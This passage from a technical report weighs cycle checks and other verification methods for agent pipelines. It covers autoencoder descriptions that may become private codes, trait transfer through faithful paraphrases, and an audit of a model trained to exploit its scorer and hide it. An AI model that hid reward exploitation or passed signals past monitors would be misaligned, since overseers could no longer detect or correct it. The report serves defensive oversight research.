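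Keeping the return model fixed is only a partial safeguard if its score still serves as a reward. The forward agent can learn which outputs produce a match from that model, whether or not they are correct. Chu and colleagues' invisible patterns worked on a network whose training had finished, although that training had made it unusually easy to influence. A developer who uses loop closure as a reward would therefore benefit from keeping a second return model out of training and using it only to test the result.

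### Putting a model's internal state into words

Anthropic has deliberately trained both ends of a loop to interpret language models. As a model processes text, it represents its current state as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) translate activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

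An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. In cycle-check terms, the verbalizer performs the forward step and the reconstructor performs a blind return step. The comparator is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations.

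The developers chose this design because nobody knows what an activation means, so they had no correct descriptions to train on. Instead, they treated a description as good if it allowed an accurate reconstruction. At each training step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations. Reinforcement learning then makes descriptions that led to small reconstruction errors more likely, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the same descriptions.

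Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

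### What keeps the descriptions readable

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. If the verbalizer wrote strings of meaningless symbols and the reconstructor learned to interpret them, the FVE could be just as high. In some early runs, the text did degenerate into garble while the FVE rose.

To address this, the developers first trained both models on readable text. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of ordinary writing and described what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This stage alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the joint training that followed, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence also helped keep the descriptions readable.

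These measures worked, but only by counteracting the reward. The descriptions kept Claude's layout of short paragraphs with topic headings, which had no obvious value for rebuilding activations, but their writing quality declined steadily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably turn the text into a private code, though they have not seen this happen when training started from readable text.

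### Testing for coded and invented content

A private code might lie in the exact wording of a description or in the order of its points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before the reconstructor received them. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training continued. If the reconstructor had depended on particular words or their order, these changes should have lowered it much more.

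Two other changes did lower the FVE substantially. One rewrote the description to remove contradictions, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. Both removed content as well as changing the wording, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not count the drop as clear evidence of a code.

The tests are good evidence against a code in the wording, but they cannot rule out a code in the content. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a king whenever a passage concerns a certain dynasty, even if the passage mentions no king. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention the king, and the reconstructor could use that false statement to identify the dynasty.

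The NLAs make false statements of roughly this kind. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction most. But removing false claims related to the passage did more harm than removing unrelated false ones, which suggests that some false claims carry useful information.

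This difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Repetition was a better guide, since claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. General themes were also more reliable than specific details.

More training made the descriptions more informative but not more truthful. As the FVE rose, the NLAs did better on tests of whether a reader could recover known facts from the descriptions, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6. The FVE was also a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three Claude versions but the best results on four of the five tests.

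### Starting from false descriptions

Independent researchers later tested how far the result depends on the starting descriptions. They trained two NLAs for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary descriptions and the other from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the claims fitted the text.

| Starting descriptions | FVE before joint training | FVE after | Accurate claims before | Accurate claims after |
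|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one made accurate claims about ten times as often as the other. Joint training also made the ordinary descriptions less accurate while improving their reconstruction score. In this experiment, loop closure gave almost no indication of whether the descriptions were true.

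One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, and that word helps the reconstructor a great deal. Like the imaginary king, the false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

Training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. In another run, every starting description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within the first 12% of joint training, probably because it used up limited space in the description and was the same for every activation. Rewarding closure can therefore remove irrelevant statements, but it leaves false ones if they help to close the loop.

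The small model and limited training data probably made these descriptions worse than Anthropic's. In the NLA for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme and 24% of claims about specific details were accurate. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the small model's NLA with almost no accurate claims.

### Traits that pass through neutral data

In these loops, one model's output contained information that a human reader would miss. Something similar can happen when one model's output becomes another's training data, even if nobody rewards either model for passing on a signal. Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a "student" copy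 of the same model chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether this could happen through ordinary sentences with a fixed meaning. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words associated with the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

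In a second test, the teacher had to paraphrase insults to its favourite animal, such as the claim that dolphins are "vicious bullies". The table shows how much more often the student chose that animal than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
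| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

Students that learned from a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the insults showed no significant change, so frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the effect. A second model flagged doubtful paraphrases, and the researchers read these. They found that only 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases for dolphins and 0.1% for eagles had softened or reversed the insult. However, people did not check the full set of paraphrases for fidelity, so subtle differences in meaning may remain.

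This is a serious limit on cycle checks, because the fidelity score worked much like a comparator in a paraphrase chain. It compared each new version with the original sentence, and every training example passed. The signal was in the choice among equally faithful wordings, which a good comparator is supposed to ignore.

The experiments all involve training, so they are not evidence that an agent acquires a preference for dolphins by reading a message. The risk arises when a company trains new agents on text that older agents wrote, including stored messages from a pipeline.

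### How the trait gets through

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on activations. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations in a particular direction, which they call a *steering vector*. The shift slightly changes everything the model writes, even numbers. A student of the same model can imitate those small changes by learning a similar shift, which also changes what it says about cats.

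They tested this by interfering with the vector in both the teacher and the student. When they removed it from the teacher but left the instruction in place, the numbers the teacher produced transmitted almost none of the preference. When they reset the student's activations along its learned direction to their original values, more than half of the preference disappeared. The same vector would have a different effect in a different model, which helps explain why subliminal learning rarely crosses from one model to another. This is another reason to prefer a variety of models in a pipeline.

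The effect is also fragile in open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when developers trained a small add-on to the model, a common money-saving method called LoRA, and not when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. One Qwen model, trained to pick up a preference for wolves, mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with an empty prompt.

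These limits make accidental transfer less likely in many settings, but LoRA is widely used and agents often keep the same system prompt. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so it is unclear whether these limits apply to Gisler and colleagues' results.

### What paraphrasing removed

In Gisler and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment, the biased model wrote the paraphrases itself, so each one was another chance to pass on the trait. The experiment does not show what would have happened if a neutral model had rewritten them afterwards.

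A neutral paraphraser should help most when the signal depends on exact wording, and less when the signal lies in what the text says or tends to mention. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing every training example with another model did not reliably remove a transferred bias.

Transfer can also weaken when the student's instructions paraphrase the teacher's, according to an earlier finding by Schrodi and colleagues that Gisler and colleagues report. That fits the sensitivity to context that Nief and colleagues found, but paraphrasing changes when the trait appears without removing its source from the data.

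Paraphrasing is therefore more useful as a test than as a filter. If the return step works on the original output but fails on a faithful paraphrase by another model, the output's wording probably contains a code. If the return step works on both, the operator has ruled out that kind of code but not a bias in the content.

### Looking beyond single messages

Some signals are too weak to find in one message but can be detected across thousands. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, examined short answers written by models with a hidden bias toward a topic, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They turned each answer into a numerical representation of its meaning, subtracted the representation of an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences. They looked up the 20 words nearest to this average in a large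 vocabulary.

When the reference was an unbiased copy of the model that wrote the answers, at least one of the 20 words was related to the true topic in 97% of cases, and to any given wrong topic in 7%. With other models as the reference, the figures were 57% and 11%. The words often pointed to a general area, such as religion, rather than the exact topic. Every answer in these sets came from a biased model, so a bias in a small part of a dataset would be harder to find.

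The averaging works for the same reason that round-trip scores are better for ranking translation systems than for judging single sentences. An operator could do the same with stored handoffs by comparing a month of one agent's messages with another model's versions of them.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They have the teacher produce datasets for several different tasks and train a separate copy of the student on each. The trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, whereas the skills for each task should vary. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is a matrix that records how the changes vary across datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

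S⁻¹Δ̄.

When the components vary independently, this amounts to dividing each one's average by its variance. Suppose a skill contributes 5 units on average with a variance of 5, and the trait contributes 1 unit with a variance of 0.1. The skill's average is five times the trait's, but after the division the skill scores 1 and the trait scores 10.

Egan and colleagues recovered preferences for animals this way without telling the method what to look for. Removing the direction they found suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks. But the method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. To learn what a direction represents, they amplify it and watch how the model's answers change. The method also requires access to the weights and several rounds of training, so it can be used to inspect a new agent before use but not to check live messages.

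### A deliberately misaligned model

The closest thing to a test of a cycle-trained tool on a misaligned agent is an audit that used NLAs. Researchers had trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate in its recipes. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits.

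Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with NLAs succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the target's training data. Auditors without NLAs succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other tools for examining the model's internal state. In a typical success, the auditor triggered one of the odd habits, and the NLA described it as a known bias of the scoring system.

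Most attempts still failed, and the choice of activation mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs trained on a later layer of the model mentioned individual habits but not the motive. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditors found.

The auditor read the descriptions and did not use the reconstruction score to decide whether the model was misaligned, so the experiment gives no detection rate for loop closure. None of the other studies of jointly trained loops or subliminal learning described above measures how often a cycle check flags either a deliberately misaligned agent or a sound one doing the same work.

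The same model could be used for such a test. Suppose a user asks for an omelette with three ingredients and the model adds chocolate. Translating the recipe into German and back wouldn't reveal the addition, because the chocolate would still be in the recipe. But if a separate model reconstructed the request from the recipe, it might write "a chocolate omelette", which a comparator could flag as something the user didn't ask for. Running the same requests through an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 would give the false-alarm rate.

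## Cost, false alarms and cheaper checks

A cycle check adds at least two model calls to a handoff, one to rebuild the original content and one to compare the result with the source. At current prices, the two calls together often cost a few cents or less. Paying people to investigate the handoffs it flags can easily cost more than the check.

### Calls and delay

In a pipeline with ten handoffs, checking every handoff takes 20 extra calls. A single loop around the whole pipeline takes two, although its return step has to undo ten conversions at once. Checking a random tenth of the handoffs also takes two calls per run on average.

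A check that formalizes content twice, like the one on Texas traffic and wildlife laws, needs two model calls if the agent's output is already a formula, or three if it is prose. After a mismatch, each round of diagnosis and repair can take four more calls, so three rounds could bring the total to 14 or 15 for one handoff.

The two calls in an ordinary cycle check must run in sequence because the comparator needs the rebuilt text. If each call takes ten seconds and the pipeline waits for every result, ten checks add 200 seconds. An operator can avoid most of this delay by letting the next agent start while the check runs and waiting for the result only before steps that are hard to undo, such as payments.

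*COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested a design of this kind, in which a monitoring model reviews each agent's work in the background. If it finds an error, the system returns to an earlier state and tries again. On hard arithmetic problems without monitoring, the average run took 15.6 seconds and accuracy was 64.0%. When the monitor was the same model as the agents, the average run took 22.7 seconds and accuracy was 68.8%. When it was a different model, the figures were 15.0 seconds and 69.9%. The monitor did not use a cycle check and the models were small, but the result suggests that background checking need not slow a pipeline much.

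### A budget for ten handoffs

Suppose the original content and the agent's output are each 2,000 tokens long. The return step might read 2,500 tokens, including its instructions, and write 2,000. The comparator might read 5,000 tokens and write 500.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed matching prices for several models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol cost a quarter as much. Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.10 and $0.50. At these prices, the checks would add the following costs to 1,000 runs of a ten-handoff pipeline.

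| Models used for the check | Every handoff | One handoff in ten, or a single loop |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model for both calls | $1,600 | $160 |
| Mid-priced model for both calls | $400 | $40 |
| Small model for the return step, mid-priced comparator | $163 | $16 |
| Small model for both calls | $20 | $2 |

The estimates leave out extended reasoning, which would add output tokens. They also assume that the single loop processes texts of the same length as the other checks.

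In the budget above, 1,000 comparison calls cost $15 with a mid-priced model and $0.75 with a small one. Laban and colleagues estimated the cost of using GPT-5.4 as the comparator at about $4 per 1,000 judgments, which they considered too expensive for their experiment because it would have roughly doubled the budget. Their purpose-built programs took effort to write but cost nothing to run.

The relative cost of a check depends on how much work the agent does. Anthropic gives the example of an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 that costs $0.58. Checking a 2,000-token handoff from that session with the same model would add $0.08, or about 14%. But if an agent only reads one 2,000-token message and writes another, a check with the same model costs more than the agent's own work.

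Sampling costs the same as a single loop. Checking a tenth of the handoffs can catch at most about a tenth of the faults, so it offers little protection to any one run, but it can show that an agent is getting worse. With a detection rate of 94.5% and a false-alarm rate of 8.3%, a rise in faulty handoffs from 2% to 6% would raise the share of flagged handoffs from 10.0% to 13.5%. That difference would be fairly clear in a sample of 1,000. Sampled checks can also run later at lower prices. Anthropic halves its prices for batch requests, and OpenAI takes 30% to 40% off for some models if the customer can wait two to eight hours.

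### Why most flags may be false

The rates in that example come from claimcheck's results on Dafny specifications. About half of the Dafny pairs in the benchmark were faulty, so 92% of the flags identified real faults. Faults should be much rarer in a working pipeline.

Suppose 2% of handoffs are faulty. Then 1,000 runs with ten handoffs each contain 200 faulty handoffs and 9,800 sound ones. The check flags 189 of the faulty handoffs and 813 (8.3%) of the sound ones, so only about 19% of its 1,002 flags mark actual faults.

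False alarms also affect many runs in which nothing went wrong. If they are independent, the chance that a sound ten-handoff run raises at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.083)¹⁰ = 58%.

In practice, false alarms would probably cluster around certain kinds of message, such as rules with several exceptions. They would then affect fewer runs, but their total number would stay the same.

If a person spends five minutes on each flag and earns $40 an hour, reviewing all 1,002 flags costs about $3,300. That is about 20 times the cost of the model calls with a small return model and a mid-priced comparator. Reviewers who find that four in five flags are false may start to dismiss flags without looking closely. To make half the flags real at the same detection rate, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 8.3% to 1.9%.

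### Adding a second check

An operator can run a second check on the flagged handoffs and send a person only those that fail both checks. This adds little to the cost because only about a tenth of the handoffs need the second check. If the two checks have the same error rates and make independent mistakes, the false-alarm rate falls from 8.3% to 0.7% (0.083²), and the detection rate falls from 94.5% to 89.3% (0.945²).

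Two models' mistakes are rarely independent, however. The formula that Gorbett and colleagues used for pairs of judges gives the effect of a correlation ρ. The share of sound handoffs that both checks flag is

0.083² + ρ × 0.083 × 0.917.

The same formula applies to detection. These are the results for the 10,000 handoffs:

| Checks | Real flags | False flags | Faults missed | Flags that are real | Sound runs with a flag |
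|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 189 | 813 | 11 | 19% | 58% |
| Two checks, independent | 179 | 68 | 21 | 73% | 7% |
| Two checks, correlation 0.3 | 182 | 291 | 18 | 38% | 26% |
| Two checks, correlation 0.5 | 184 | 440 | 16 | 29% | 37% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 between the checks leaves more than four times as many false flags as independent checks would. Repeating a check with the same model would probably help least. A second check that works differently, such as a program that compares the numbers in the two texts, should make fewer of the same mistakes.

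An operator who is more worried about missed faults can run both checks on every handoff and act on a flag from either one. If the checks' errors are independent, this catches 99.7% of faults but raises the false-alarm rate to 15.9%. It also doubles the number of model calls.

### What the alternatives can detect

Other checks may be cheaper than a round trip or better suited to a particular fault.

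| Check | Extra work per handoff | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle check | Two model calls | Changes in meaning that survive the return step | Shared misreadings, reversed codes, errors that the return step repairs |
| Direct judge | One model call | Any difference between source and output | Differences the judge overlooks because it knows what to expect |
| Exact comparison | A short program | Any change to listed names, numbers or passages | Changes in meaning elsewhere |
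| Running tests | Computing time, and effort to write the tests | Wrong behavior in the tested cases | Cases nobody thought to test |
| Redundant agent | The whole task again, plus a comparison | Mistakes that only one agent makes | Mistakes that both agents make |
| Separate code path | A second program, often with a model call | Errors that appear when different software runs or reads the output | A misunderstood task, if the comparator shares the misunderstanding |

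The direct judge is the closest substitute. If the return step uses a small model, skipping it in all 10,000 checks saves only about $12.50. But at the 14.4% false-alarm rate that Amster and colleagues measured on Dafny, an informed direct judge would raise about 600 more false alarms than the cycle check and add about $2,000 to the review bill, so it would cost more overall. However, the cycle check's advantage disappeared with the strongest judge in their tests.

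Tests are usually the better choice when the output is a program. Amster and colleagues cite the Verus-SpecGym benchmark, in which a model acting as judge missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that an executable test caught. They also cite AlphaVerus, which looks for a trivial program that satisfies a specification. In the sorting example, that could be a program that always returns an empty list. A similar test for a payment rule would ask a model to find an invoice that the rule approves but the policy forbids.

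Having a redundant agent repeat the work costs more when the task is long. Repeating ten of Anthropic's example coding sessions would add $5.80, compared with $0.80 for ten cycle checks with the same model. The second agent works from the original content, so there is no return step that could hide the first agent's errors. But two agents may write different plans that are both good, so comparing their outputs is useful mainly for tasks with one right answer.

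### Protecting text that must not change

When an agent edits a document, most of the text should usually stay the same, and a program can check this exactly. Suppose an agent changes a paper's title while a co-author revises another section. If the agent saves the whole file from the copy it first read, with only the title changed, it erases the co-author's revision.

*REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses such problems with an *edit contract*. For each edit, the contract states which version of the document the agent read, which files it may change, how many lines it may alter and which passages must not change. For a title change, it might allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name and the section labels. One model drafts the contract from the user's instruction, another reviews it, and a program enforces it. The editing agent cannot loosen the terms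 once it starts editing. If someone else changes the document in the meantime, the agent must start from the new version or abandon the edit.

The main test consisted of 144 attempts to edit documents in the typesetting language LaTeX. RevGuard saved none of the planted faults, and the agents completed 94.4% of the tasks. A larger test compared contracts with other ways of saving edits, including Git, a version-control program that combines changes made by different people.

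| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted edits without a contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Git merge without a contract | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git merged the changes without a conflict in 176 cases. It handled all 36 cases in which the only problem was that the document had changed in the meantime. In the other cases, a clean merge showed only that the changes fitted together as text, not that the agent had permission to make them.

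In the 48 attempts in the main test that used a reviewed contract, editing cost $3.48, drafting the contracts cost $0.46 and reviewing them cost $0.07. Drafting and review therefore added about 15%, or roughly a cent per edit. The review made seven of the 48 contracts fit the task better but did not increase the number of completed tasks.

The planted faults broke rules that a contract can state exactly, so the perfect record is weak evidence about how well contracts catch other errors. In a later test, an agent was supposed to change a section heading but changed the same phrase in a nearby comment instead. The edit satisfied the contract, and only a separate test of the result caught the mistake. A cycle check might also have caught it, since a model describing the edit would have reported a changed comment. The two methods could work together, with a program protecting the text that should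 not change and a model checking the few lines that should.

### Checking through a separate code path

Some errors cannot be detected with the software that produced them. For example, if an agent writes a spreadsheet formula using a library that does not calculate formulas, a wrong result appears only when another program opens the file.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) studies Leni, an AI business analyst that checks for such errors. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the spreadsheet, LibreOffice recalculates it, and separate code reads the values back. A small model trained for the purpose compares the values with the user's request. If it finds a problem, Claude tries to correct it. Dastidar calls this a *verification loop*. Unlike a cycle check, it examines the result of the work instead of rebuilding the request.

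On 400 spreadsheet tasks, Leni scored 91.25%, compared with 80.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. Only 1.5 points of this 11-point gain came from the loop, and the rest came from better instructions and organization of the work. The loop ran on 397 tasks, 40 of which contained an error. It flagged eight of the 40 and led to a correct repair in six cases. It raised no false alarms on the other 357 tasks.

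This check rarely raises a flag, but an operator can trust the flags it raises. At the same rates, it would catch only 40 of the 200 faults in the pipeline example, compared with 189 at claimcheck's rates, but it would raise few or no false alarms. The comparison is rough because the tasks were very different. The Leni figures also come from the company that sells the system, and Dastidar does not report how much delay the loop adds.

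The choice of comparator may have mattered. When Claude checked its own spreadsheets, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. This was a single run without an independent large model, so it cannot show whether the small model's advantage came from its independence or its special training.

### When automatic correction makes things worse

A pipeline can avoid the cost of human review by sending every flagged message back to an agent for correction. But the agent may then damage messages that were sound. Dastidar gives a condition for when such a loop helps:

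(1 − p)cr > pfb.

Here p is the probability that a step is correct before the check, c is the detection rate, and r is the share of detected faults the agent repairs. The false-alarm rate is f, and b is the share of false alarms that lead the agent to damage a correct message. The left side is the share of steps the loop repairs, and the right side is the share it damages.

With the 2% fault rate, claimcheck's Dafny rates and an agent that repairs 75% of detected faults, as in the spreadsheet study, the loop helps only if the agent damages fewer than about 17% of the sound messages it is asked to correct. If it damages 10%, the chance that all ten handoffs are sound rises from 82% to 87%, but if it damages 30%, that chance falls to 74%.

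An agent asked to correct a sound message may well damage it, because the request implies that something is wrong. An operator can reduce this risk by allowing the agent to leave the message unchanged, and can measure b by sending the agent sound messages with false flags.

### Which handoffs repay a cycle check

With human review, whether a check is worthwhile depends mainly on how much an undetected fault would cost. Let L be that loss, K the cost of running the check and R the cost of reviewing a flag. If reviewers correct every real fault they see, the check pays for itself when

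(1 − p)cL > K + [(1 − p)c + pf]R.

With the figures used so far, K is about 1.6 cents and R is $3.33. The check is then worth running if an undetected fault would cost more than about $19. If only one handoff in 1,000 is faulty, the threshold rises to about $310, because the operator pays for nearly as many false alarms to catch far fewer faults.

A cheap exact test also raises the fault cost at which a cycle check becomes worthwhile. If a program that compares numbers already catches 90% of the faults, the cycle check can find only the remaining 10%. Even if it catches 94.5% of those, an undetected fault must cost about $160 to justify the check. Where an exact test covers everything that matters, such as a bank account number that must pass through the pipeline unchanged, a cycle check adds only expense.

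To keep false alarms down, the handoff should preserve nearly everything the check compares. The return step should also be easier than the forward step, as it is when a model translates a payment order back into English.

Cycle checks are best suited to handoffs in which an agent turns a written rule into a database query, a configuration file or an instruction that the system will use repeatedly. If the rule limits payments to 5,000 euros except for approved suppliers, a program can compare the figure, and a cycle check can test whether the agent's version kept the exception. One check when the rule changes can protect thousands of later payments, so even an expensive model and a careful human review would cost little per payment.

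Research summaries and open-ended plans are poor candidates for cycle-consistency checks, because a reviewer would spend most of the time on harmless differences. A judge that checks the output directly against a list of the facts and restrictions it must preserve would probably be cheaper and raise fewer false alarms.
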